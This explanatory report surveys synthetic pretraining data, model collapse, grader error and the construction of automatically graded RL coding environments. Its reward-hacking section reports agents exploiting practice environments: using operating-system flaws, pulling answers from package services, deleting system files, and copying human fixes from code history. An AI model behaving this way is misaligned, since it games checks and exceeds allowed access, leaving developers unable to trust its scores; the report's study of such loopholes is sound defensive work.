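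Reading samples of the output is not a reliable substitute for these tests. When Niklaus and colleagues asked two models for mathematics problems, Qwen3 followed the instructions every time, while SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution in only 68% of cases. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better, probably because the text was more varied. Of 1,000 samples from Qwen3, 115 had the same opening, compared with at most three from SmolLM2.

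### How much the text helps

Some of the published gains are large. *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so its result is a vendor's claim about its own product.

| Study | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered web text | The same loss 5 to 10 times faster |
| *BeyondWeb* (vendor) | Open web data | Training up to 7.7 times faster |
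| Yu and Xiong | Repeating a small corpus | As good as 3.4 to 5.2 times as many unique tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | Repeating a small corpus, with carefully tuned settings | As good as 1.48 to 1.80 times as much original text |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Much of the difference between these results comes from the baseline each team chose. Unfiltered web text is easier to improve on than a good corpus that the developer already uses efficiently.

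Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed natural web text with rephrased text or synthetic textbooks in different proportions, and measured the loss on 14 kinds of text from The Pile and on Wikipedia articles. The fivefold to tenfold speedup came from mixing one part rephrased text with two parts web text, and only with larger amounts of training data. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse, although a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

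In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. High shares of synthetic text hurt larger models more. The largest model in the study was far smaller than commercial ones, so the speedup may not carry over to them.

Kang and colleagues also left out the compute needed to write the text, which can offset much of the saving. For example, if a 1-billion-parameter model needs 100 billion tokens of web text to reach a certain loss, but only 20 billion tokens of the mixture, training compute falls from 6 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. However, the study's 7-billion-parameter generator would need about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP to rewrite a third of the mixture. This brings the total to 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about half the compute needed with web text alone, rather than a fifth. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture, the rewriting would add less than 2% to training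 compute. A developer can also spread the compute for rewriting over several models by reusing the text.

Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the filtered corpus DCLM. Models trained on DCLM averaged 13.77 across 12 benchmarks, while models trained on an equal mixture of FinePhrase's tables and high-quality web text averaged 17.18. The table format raised scores on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points, but every format did worse than DCLM on two tests of everyday common sense. The team says some of the improvement may come from training on text that looks like the benchmark questions.

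Rewriting can also make use of pages that a filter would reject. A model trained only on high-quality web pages scored 11.82. Replacing half of those pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score to 12.99, even though a model trained on raw low-quality pages scored only 8.83. Better rewriting could therefore add to the supply of usable text, as well as restating text already in use.

Even BeyondWeb describes good synthetic pretraining data as hard to make, harder to make work for larger models, and potentially extremely expensive.

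### Rewriting compared with repeating

A developer with a small, excellent corpus can repeat it without generating any new text, so rewriting is only worthwhile if it works better than repetition. Patel and Han listed whether it does as an open question after their experiment on existing text. Chai and Xiong found that too many repeats do harm. According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), this happens because the model starts to memorise the text. A rewritten version contains the same facts in different words, so memorising the original wording is less useful.

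The Kimi Team tested this on an early version of its model. In each run, it trained the model on the same encyclopedia-style text, then measured the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated 10 times | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version, repeated 10 times | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions, used once each | 28.94% |

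A single rewrite brought 70% of the total gain and required about a tenth as much generation. This may be why the Kimi Team rewrote each of its other large collections at most twice. The evidence is limited because it is a developer's own result on one test of factual recall. The Kimi Team also doesn't name the rewriting model, which may have added facts that weren't in the original text.

Kim and colleagues tested how much expansion could achieve with unlimited compute. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, tuning the number of repetitions and the settings that discourage memorising. The best model trained on repeated text alone reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites per document lowered the loss to 3.41, which they estimate would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much original text. The improvement had almost levelled off at 32 rewrites. Joining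 the rewrites into long documents raised the multiple to 1.64, and inserting worked reasoning raised it to 1.80.

Replacing a little human text can take a lot of generated text. Rewriting each of the 164,000 documents 32 times, at an average of 708 tokens per rewrite, produced about 3.7 billion tokens. These had the same effect as 96 million tokens of additional web text, so each rewritten token was worth less than 3% of a new one. Each token of inserted reasoning was worth more, about 7%. A developer who can buy another 100 million tokens of equally good text cheaply may be better off doing that.

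Yu and Xiong's larger gains also come from a similar shortage of text. They gave each model a tenth of the text it would ideally train on, and compared SynPro with repeating that text until the model stopped improving. At 2 billion parameters, the model trained on repeated text performed as well as one trained on 21.8 billion unique tokens, and the SynPro model performed as well as one trained on 73.9 billion. But they measured this with benchmark questions, and SynPro turns many documents into questions and answers. At this size, SynPro even beat training on an equal amount of new web text, with 58.6% accuracy against 57.8%. Faithful rewrites cannot contain more facts than their sources, so the question-and-answer format, or knowledge from the rewriter, probably explains part of the gain.

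Roberts and colleagues ran the fairest comparison because they counted the compute used for rewriting toward the compute budget. They started with 5 billion tokens of educational web text and trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model's rewriter was the same size as the model and had been trained for one pass over the same 5 billion tokens. Because a rewriter trained this way doesn't reliably follow instructions, the team also gave it 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. This setup limited how much outside knowledge the rewriter could add.

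Training on a mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best result from repeating the original text at every model size. With repetition alone, the models got worse after about three passes. The best share of rewritten text grew with the compute budget. For the largest model, it rose from 13% when the budget allowed three passes through the original text to 71% when it allowed 24. At 71%, generating the rewrites took about a third of all the compute. The accounting leaves out the compute used to pretrain the rewriter, but that is only one pass through the original text, or about 4% of the largest budget.

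On question answering, however, the largest model did slightly better with repetition than with rewriting until the budget exceeded six passes. In a separate test with the DCLM corpus, rewriting helped less. A developer with plenty of unused text, or with only enough compute for a few passes, therefore has less reason to rewrite.

### How much comes from a stronger model

The gains from rewriting could come from clearer presentation or from knowledge the rewriting model adds. The difference matters most to the leading developers, who have no stronger model to copy. If the gains come mainly from added knowledge, rewriting can help weaker models catch up but does little for the strongest ones.

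In most tests, larger rewriters don't produce much better text, which suggests that the rewriter's knowledge isn't the main cause of the benefit. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further gain and sometimes did worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at about 1 billion parameters, even for a student model with 6.2 billion parameters. That student scored 16.85 with text from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 17.06 with text from one twelve times as large.

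The results looked different for mathematics and code in another experiment, where Roberts and colleagues used rewrites from SmolLM2. That model had trained on specialist collections of mathematics and code that the team's web text lacked. Training only on its rewrites, rather than only on natural text, cut the error on mathematics from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte and the error on code from 1.04 to 0.53. Clearer wording alone is unlikely to explain gains that large, and the team concluded that the rewrites had passed on SmolLM2's own skills.

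On general text, however, a model trained partly on rewrites can outperform the model that wrote them. The same experiment included a 22-billion-parameter model whose training text was 32% rewrites, the best share predicted from smaller runs. It predicted text better than SmolLM2, the rewriter, on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. Its average across all 16 was still slightly worse, mainly because of code and social media.

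A model gains much less from text it writes without a source document. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a Llama model trained repeatedly on about 5 million tokens of its own output improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension tests but not on mathematics, and it got worse at writing code. General pretraining text from Common Corpus, an existing collection, often helped just as much on the comprehension tests.

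A leading developer can therefore still rewrite its best documents to help a model learn what they contain. But the large gains in mathematics and code came from using a rewriter with better training in those subjects, and the developer of the strongest model can't get such a rewriter from anyone else. It has to produce better solutions itself, for example by having its model make many attempts and keeping the ones that pass a check, and each discarded attempt uses additional compute.

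## What limits machine-made data

A developer with no stronger model to copy has to generate text with its own model. It isn't clear how much the model can learn from this text, since it produced the text using only what it had already learned. If it can learn very little, fast generation can't do much for the leading developers.

### Why output seems unable to add information

An old result in information theory appears to settle the matter. Let W be some fact about the world, let X be everything a developer has collected, including the prompts, and let Y be anything that a model or program makes from X. Then:

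I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Under the data processing inequality, processing can preserve or lose what the data reveals about the world, W, but can't add to it. Random choices during generation don't help, because they carry no information about W.

Suppose a town elects a mayor a week after a developer finishes collecting text. A model trained on that text could write a million fluent reports of the result, but someone who read them all would know no more about who won than someone who had read only the opinion polls from before the election.

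The objection is decisive for facts of this kind. But mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to use what the data contains. A Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, so the solution adds no information in this sense, but it is still useful because finding it takes work.

### What computation can add

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a kind of information that depends on how much compute the learner has. They consider all the programs that can predict a dataset within a time limit and choose the one that minimises this total:

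length of the program + bits needed to encode the data using the program

The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a learner with that much compute can extract. The second term covers whatever still looks random to that learner. The area between the model's loss curve and its final loss in a training run gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. If the loss falls a long way over a long period, the model is absorbing a lot of structure.

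Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A simple rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The team applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost immediately and then had little left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random cells. With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained.

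The three rules are equally short, take the same compute to run, and add no information in the traditional sense, yet only rule 54 produced data that a model could learn much from. The game-playing system AlphaZero is a larger example. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules already determined which moves were good, but finding those moves took a great deal of computation.

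A model can learn from data generated by working out the consequences of what the developer already has. Most of mathematics and a good deal of programming are work of this kind. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity, their measure of how much structure a model with limited compute can learn from data, doesn't show whether that structure is relevant to a particular task, so developers still need test runs.

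*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes how its team expanded about 80 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia articles, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models trained on ordinary documents, even after the team had taught those two to answer such questions. But the model did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which the source articles didn't contain. Some of its skill came from outside the articles, because the team used a leading model to produce examples of reasoning.

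### What checking can add

A developer can also improve a model's output by checking it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how many good answers a model can produce but not recognise. They trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and counted an answer as right if it was within 1%.

| Answer counted | Share right |
|---|---|
| The model's single answer | 20.2% |
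| The model's own favourite among 50 candidates | 19.2% |
| The best of the 50 candidates | 60.4% |

Generating 50 candidates tripled the chance that at least one was right, but the model's own ranking did not help find it. A reliable checker could find it by marking each candidate right or wrong. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, and picking one candidate out of 50 takes less than six.

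The data processing inequality allows this because the filtered data depends on the checker as well as on the model. Checkers differ in what they add. A program that tests eigenvalues adds no new fact about the world, and only does some computing that the model failed to do. A chemist who tries a proposed reaction and finds that it doesn't work adds a fact that may not be in any training set. More chips speed up the calculation, but the chemist still has to wait for the reaction.

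### How the grader's errors set the useful output

Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of problems correctly, and a grader accepts 95% of the right answers. The quality of the data then depends mostly on how many wrong answers the grader lets through:

share of kept answers that are right = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

where a is the share of the model's answers that are right, t is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers, and adds a harder set of problems on which the model is right only 2% of the time.

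| Model is right | Grader accepts wrong answers | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 20% | 1% | 190 | 8 | 96% |
| 2% | 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 2% | 1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |

Generating ten times as many answers on the easier problems would give the developer 1,900 right answers and 800 wrong ones, so the data would still be only 70% right. If the training run needs data that is at least 95% right, a pipeline using the grader with a 10% error rate produces no usable data, however fast it generates answers. The grader's error rate therefore limits the useful output, especially on hard problems, where wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and where a developer has most to gain from new data.

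Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because a developer can use more compute to replace the rejected answers but not to remove the wrong ones that the grader accepts. If a stricter grader rejected half of the right answers but accepted only 0.1% of the wrong ones, the developer would keep about 100 right answers and one wrong one from the easier set. Doubling the number of drafts would replace most of the lost right answers.

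A developer could use the compute for a second grader instead. If two graders each accept 10% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, only 1% of wrong answers get past both. But two copies of the same model don't make independent mistakes. If the model learned a false claim about a drug, every copy would approve it.

How much accuracy the data needs is a separate question, and Feng and colleagues have an encouraging result on it. They studied a simple classifier that sorts examples into two classes and learns from unlimited synthetic data. In theory, it becomes perfectly accurate as long as the generator's error rate stays below

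1 / (1 + f/t)

The limit is the generator error rate at which the grader keeps as many wrong labels as right ones. For the grader that is wrong 10% of the time, the limit is about 90%, so a generator that is wrong 80% of the time is good enough, but one that is wrong 98% of the time teaches the classifier the opposite of the truth. The result relies on wrong labels cancelling out in a large enough sample. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, and reinforcement learning pushes a model toward them, a problem known as reward hacking.

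Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied how a verifier's consistent mistakes affect a model over many rounds of training. In their mathematical analysis, the verifier has a roughly correct estimate of the answer and accepts any example close enough to it. At first, training on the accepted examples improves the model, because the verifier removes some of the random error. As the rounds continue, the model moves toward the verifier's estimate, including any error in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up.

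The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier filtered the images, the generator eventually produced digits that looked about as sharp as those from one trained on all 60,000 real images, but without a verifier the digits degenerated.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries as training data, selecting the summaries with the newer Llama 3 gave worse results than selecting them with Llama 2 itself. A developer therefore has to measure a grader's errors on the output it will judge, which requires examples of known quality.

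### Model collapse

Training models on unchecked output, generation after generation, can make them steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces it to three kinds of error that build up.

The main limit on machine-made data comes from sampling. If one document in 1,000 concerns a rare disease and a perfect model generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a model trained only on those documents can't write about the disease, and neither can its successors. Rare material therefore disappears first. With 10,000 documents, the chance of losing the disease in one generation is below 0.01%, so larger samples delay the loss.

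The second kind of error occurs when a model is too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The third comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every 64-token passage in the dataset, and fine-tuned the next copy on those continuations. One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about church architecture, while the model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

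The average damage was milder than this example suggests. The later models still learned part of the task, and performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, and less rare material. They also produced some text that the first model would never have generated, because each model had learned its predecessors' mistakes and added its own.

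A developer would have little reason to discard the real data after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding earlier data with keeping all of it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next model. Each generation predicted real test stories less well when the new stories replaced the old ones, but when the team added them to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

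The larger amount of data was only part of the explanation. Another test enlarged the synthetic dataset each time but left out the original stories, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern mathematically in a simple linear model. If the first model's error is 1, the errors are roughly as follows.

| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | After many more rounds |
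|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each time | 10 | Grows steadily |
| Latest output only, more each time | 2.9 | Grows slowly without limit |
| Original data and all output so far | At most 1.5 | Never exceeds about 1.64 |

When machine-made data accumulates alongside the existing data, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the errors it adds shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum levels off at about 1.64, which prevents a runaway decline but is still worse than the initial error of 1. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes this objection, noting that a model trained on real data plus a great deal of accumulated output can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

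*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof of "strong model collapse", in which a model's errors can stop shrinking as a developer adds more data, even if only 0.1% of the training set is synthetic. This is compatible with the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who studied a different question, whether errors grow from one generation to the next. The proof assumes that nobody filters the synthetic data, but developers normally do.

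In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They concluded that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, where developers keep their real data and improve their filters. In the simplest sampling model, total collapse leaves a single repeated output. They calculated that the number of generations this takes grows with the size and variety of the dataset. For a dataset as large as the public web, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. Rare material would start to disappear much sooner, and Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a real threat of unknown size.

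Larger experiments give mixed evidence of collapse. In pretraining experiments by Kang and colleagues, rephrased web pages caused no degradation at the scales they expected developers to use, but synthetic textbooks produced some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. This fits the theory fairly well, because a rephrased page keeps the variety of its human source. But the experiments covered only one generation of synthetic data.

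Theorists are still working out how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) attempts to bound that amount, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026) examines how far checking synthetic data can reduce it. The October paper cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data performed much better than the unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. Developers, including the K2 Team, already use synthetic data while the question remains open. On current evidence, a developer that keeps its human data and checks what it adds has little reason to fear a general collapse, but it could still lose variety.

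### Loss of variety

Average test scores don't always show a loss of variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that generates faces. When they kept all the data, the faces remained recognisable and varied in major ways, such as between men and women, but details such as glasses and other accessories disappeared.

Normal ways of generating text make this worse. Developers often set models to avoid unlikely tokens because this makes the text more coherent. A common setting drops the least likely options at each step, which together might account for 10% of the probability. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) argues that this removes rare skills from the data and weakens the usual gains from training on more of it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement experiment, models also deteriorated faster when the settings favoured likely words more strongly.

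Filtering can also reduce the variety of the data. If a grader scores essays and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring ones, the next model learns to write that kind of essay. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work in which repeated selection like this raises the average score to its maximum while eliminating variety.

The volume of generated data can grow much faster than its useful content. Suppose a certain type of software bug appears in one real program in 10,000, but in only one generated program in a million. A developer who wants 1,000 examples would have to generate about a billion programs. Asking the model for that bug by name would require far fewer programs, but someone would have to know that the bug is missing.

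Much of the practical work therefore goes into making the data varied. The PleIAs team found that one large model produced a narrow range of questions even when they rotated its instructions, so they trained a separate model to write questions. They randomly varied six properties of each question, including its type, difficulty, language and the kind of person asking. In 20% of cases, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. A model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer confidently even when it didn't know the answer.

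Using several different models may also help, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) indicates. AI systems could automate much of this by comparing generated text with real samples and writing instructions to fill the gaps. Because the comparison requires real samples, this works better where real data is scarce than where it is missing.

### Fields with no cheap check

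Most of the successes so far come from mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer in seconds. No comparable check exists for a negotiating strategy, a research proposal or a plan for reorganising a hospital. Yi and colleagues note that many training settings lack a reliable score, and that scoring the quality of open-ended writing with a single number is subjective.

A developer can have a model judge its own work, but according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, which draws on earlier studies, models that revise their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds. They often fail to fix an error even when told where it is, and sometimes their reflections reinforce a false belief. Results can improve if the grading model has something that the one that wrote the text lacked, such as a reference answer, a search engine or a detailed list of criteria,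 but someone has to supply that outside information.

Even a partial check can help. News summaries have no single correct answer, but Feng and colleagues found that imperfectly selected examples could train a model to summarise better than the model that wrote them. But in fields where the only reliable check is a specialist's opinion or the outcome of a real project, the number of checks limits the amount of trustworthy data. If a team of specialists can judge 500 business plans a week, generating a million plans instead of 5,000 gives them more to choose from but doesn't increase the number they can judge.

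### The circularity argument

Sceptics of rapid AI progress make a broader argument, which Transformer describes as a catch-22. A model can generate realistic data about a messy setting, such as a factory or a busy office, only if it has learned how that setting works, and it needs realistic data to learn that. A simulated office would therefore contain only problems the model had already learned about, and a model trained there would be unprepared for the rest.

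Self-driving cars are the sceptics' main example. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving has taken decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute this to safety and practical considerations, which limit how quickly each version can learn. The difference also follows from the information argument. A chess program contains the complete rules of chess, so the games it simulates are real games, but nobody has the complete rules of traffic, and a simulator can't supply the ones its designers left out.

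The argument is weaker when a developer can collect some real data. A simulator doesn't have to be right from the start if engineers can compare it with a few real cases, correct it and try again. Each comparison adds outside information, as a grader does. This removes the circularity, but progress depends on how quickly the real cases arrive.

Tom Davidson of Forethought has a stronger reply, which doesn't require a good simulation of the messy setting. He accepts that trained networks transfer badly, so a network trained on chess is no good at Go. But the algorithm that learned chess could also learn Go, and the transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people can learn string theory with a learning ability that evolved on the savanna. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to develop a much more efficient learning algorithm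 using digital tasks. Developers could test whether it transfers to very different digital tasks and a few real ones, then use it to learn a messy job from a modest amount of real data.

This reply rebuts the claim that progress on digital tasks can't carry over to the real world, but it is less convincing as a forecast of how soon that will happen. The algorithms in Davidson's examples did transfer, but they still needed plenty of new data in each field. AlphaZero, for example, had to play Go to learn it. Davidson's forecast requires an algorithm that learns from about as little data as a person does. He is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever be that efficient, although he thinks other approaches could be. He also concedes that today's models often learn less well from synthetic data than from human data.

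With current methods, the sceptics are largely right about messy settings, where developers have to collect a lot of real data before they can generate more. A more efficient algorithm would need less real data, but it would still need some. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and an AI system that learned as efficiently would still need a record of roughly that much driving on real roads.

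## Building practice tasks with automatic grading

Programmers have unintentionally left AI companies a large supply of practice tasks. Open-source projects record every change to their code, so an engineer can restore a program to its state before someone fixed a bug, have a model try to fix it, and grade the attempt with the test written for the original fix. Drivers and office workers don't leave this kind of record. AI agents can now turn code histories into hundreds of thousands of RL environments, but it is much harder to make sure that a high score means the model did the task properly.

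### One environment from start to finish

Suppose an open-source hotel-booking program charged guests for an extra night when the clocks changed, and a programmer later fixed the bug. To turn this bug into an environment, a developer needs the program to install and run without human input. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team automated this work. The team started with about 33.3 million pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from the code-sharing site GitHub. They dropped changes that were too large or came without tests, and favoured those linked to a bug report, which left about 1 million. For each one, an agent installs the program and the other software it needs in a container, an isolated setting that starts in the same state every time.

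The bug report becomes the task, so the model might read that guests pay for an extra night if the clocks change during their stay, and have to find and fix the cause. People write bug reports for colleagues who know the program, so they often leave things out. If the test also checks for a particular message on the corrected bill that the report doesn't mention, the model can fix the bug and still fail.

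The grader is a script that runs the tests, and it must fail on the old program and pass on the repaired one. The Qwen team's agent can switch between the two versions, so it tries its script on both and rewrites it if necessary. On one set of changes, this raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. A good grader also reruns tests that passed before the fix, so that a model can't pass by fixing the bug but breaking something else.

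A script can tell the two versions apart without testing anything. For example, one of the agent's scripts only searched the source code for certain pieces of text. Such a script can reject a correct fix that is written differently and accept a broken one that contains the expected text. The model behind the agent therefore separately checks every script for shortcuts. On a benchmark of 320 changes, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that told the versions apart in 85.0% of cases, or 77.8% once the team excluded shortcuts.

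The setting can have loopholes too. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. One warned that a model may find the human fix in the program's later history and copy it. An engineer can delete that history, let a model attempt the task, and read the successful attempts for other tricks.

The task also has to be the right difficulty. Common RL methods compare many attempts at the same task, so if every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

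1 − (1 − p)^n

In 64 attempts, a model has a 73% chance of solving a task at least once if it solves that task 2% of the time, but only a 6% chance if it solves it 0.1% of the time. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, and to check, someone may have to solve it without seeing the answer.

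Even if an agent builds an environment quickly, training in it can be slow because the model attempts each task many times. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on models from NVIDIA, each training step used 16 software tasks with 64 attempts at each, and an attempt could take up to 200 rounds of reading, editing and testing. If each round took 30 seconds, the longest attempts would last 100 minutes.

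| Step | What AI agents can do | Where people still spend time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a repository | Search project histories and install software | Deciding which skills to cover |
| Set the task | Adapt a bug report | Checking that the instructions match the grader |
| Write the grader | Write tests and run them on both versions | Deciding what counts as good work when tests don't capture it |
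| Test for loopholes | Attack the task and inspect attempts | Reviewing suspicious successes |
| Calibrate difficulty | Make dozens of attempts | Solving tasks that no model can solve |
| Train | Run the attempts and score them | Investigating new loopholes |

Most of the remaining human time is spent on judgement and checking. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an agent tries repeatedly to build each environment, and people step in only when the environment fails to run. But an environment that runs can still be wrong, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) notes that reliable tasks often require substantial manual checking.

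### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, can begin by accident. If one attempt in 64 finds a shortcut and the other 63 fail, training makes the model more likely to use the shortcut in the next round. A grader's error rate, which limits the quality of any filtered data, can therefore rise during reinforcement learning. A loophole that affected 1% of attempts when an engineer checked the task may affect most of them a few hundred steps later.

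More capable models find loopholes that engineers didn't anticipate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes agents that frequently tried to exploit their practice environments. Some used recently published flaws in the operating system, and others obtained answers from services that supply software packages. Agents also crashed environments by deleting system files. DeepSeek restricted what each container could reach and counted a crash as a failed attempt. It also rechecks tasks each time it reuses them in a new training run, because new attempts can expose faults that earlier models didn't find.

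Quality control is a continuing job. A faulty task wastes its purchase price and the compute used for every attempt at it. It can also teach the model habits that carry over to other tasks. The developer then has to find the cause and may have to repeat part of the training run.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. Environments that imitate a commercial product cost more. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as the messaging software Slack. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 replica supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times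 as much.

Environment builders told Barber and Denain that their main obstacle was keeping quality up as they produced more. Managers have to check that contractors haven't had a language model do the work, keep them motivated, and confirm that each task is sound. A researcher at an AI lab complained that many companies use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that careful work is worth its price. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it benefits if buyers agree. They projected in August 2025 that a typical attempt would soon use 500,000 tokens, and priced these at $15 per million, the public price of the model Grok 4:

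0.5 million tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

If the developer uses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on compute, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task itself would make little sense. A month later, Ryan Greenblatt gave a much lower estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), roughly $10 to $1,000 for training on a hard software task. He assumed a similar number of attempts but only $0.10 to $1 for each, compared with Mechanize's $7.50. Mechanize used a retail price, which measures what the developer could earn by selling the compute and may be well above the cost of providing it.

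The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that half of $200 tasks work as intended, compared with 95% of $2,000 tasks.

| Total cost per sound task | $200 tasks | $2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With $2,400 of compute per task | $5,200 | $4,632 |
| With $100 of compute per task | $600 | $2,211 |
| With $2,400 of compute, but faulty tasks removed before training | $2,800 | $4,505 |

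Under these assumptions, the expensive tasks are better value only if each task uses more than $1,800 of compute. Even then, the cheap tasks are better value if the developer can remove the faulty ones before training. The table leaves out the cost of removing faulty tasks and the harm from training on them, and that harm could easily be worse than the wasted compute. An automatic pipeline's low prices are therefore worth little unless it can identify its own bad tasks. *Envs-FORGE* produced verified environments for under 30 cents each, so checking and training can easily cost far more than construction.

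### Automated pipelines

The largest pipelines now produce far more coding environments than people could build by hand. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 in nine programming languages, and *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes an open collection of 45,320 Python environments built by a multi-agent system on a cluster of 64 machines. Chen and colleagues' agent built environments from 75.9% of the roughly 1 million changes that survived filtering. Adding some changes with no linked bug report brought the total to 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories.

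Better tools can greatly increase the yield of working environments. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent-driven system that raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%, which gives about 3.5 times as many environments from the same number of attempts. The system produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages. Some kinds of software remain difficult. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, their own model succeeded with 85% of Python changes but 57.5% of C and C++ changes, where programs are often harder to install.

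These counts are weak evidence of quality. Chen and colleagues found that some of their tasks had ambiguous descriptions, containers that didn't match the stated requirements, or tests that didn't match the task. They trained another agent to judge quality, and it rated the collection about as good as a much smaller earlier one. But the agent was right on 78.7% of the examples that people had labelled, so it can't replace careful review.

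Reviewing each of the 807,693 environments for 15 minutes would take a person about 202,000 hours, or 100 working years. Reviewing a random 1% would take about one working year. A sample is enough to estimate how many tasks are faulty and to find common problems, which an agent can then correct throughout the collection. Sampling won't catch a loophole that affects only one task.

DeepSeek has automated more of the review. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a process in which one agent chooses a starting point in a real project and designs the task, and another builds the container and tests. Several agents then attempt the task. An inspector reads their attempts for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes any problems before the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also trains its model to build better tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness, but still describes the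 model's ability to build them as far from perfect.

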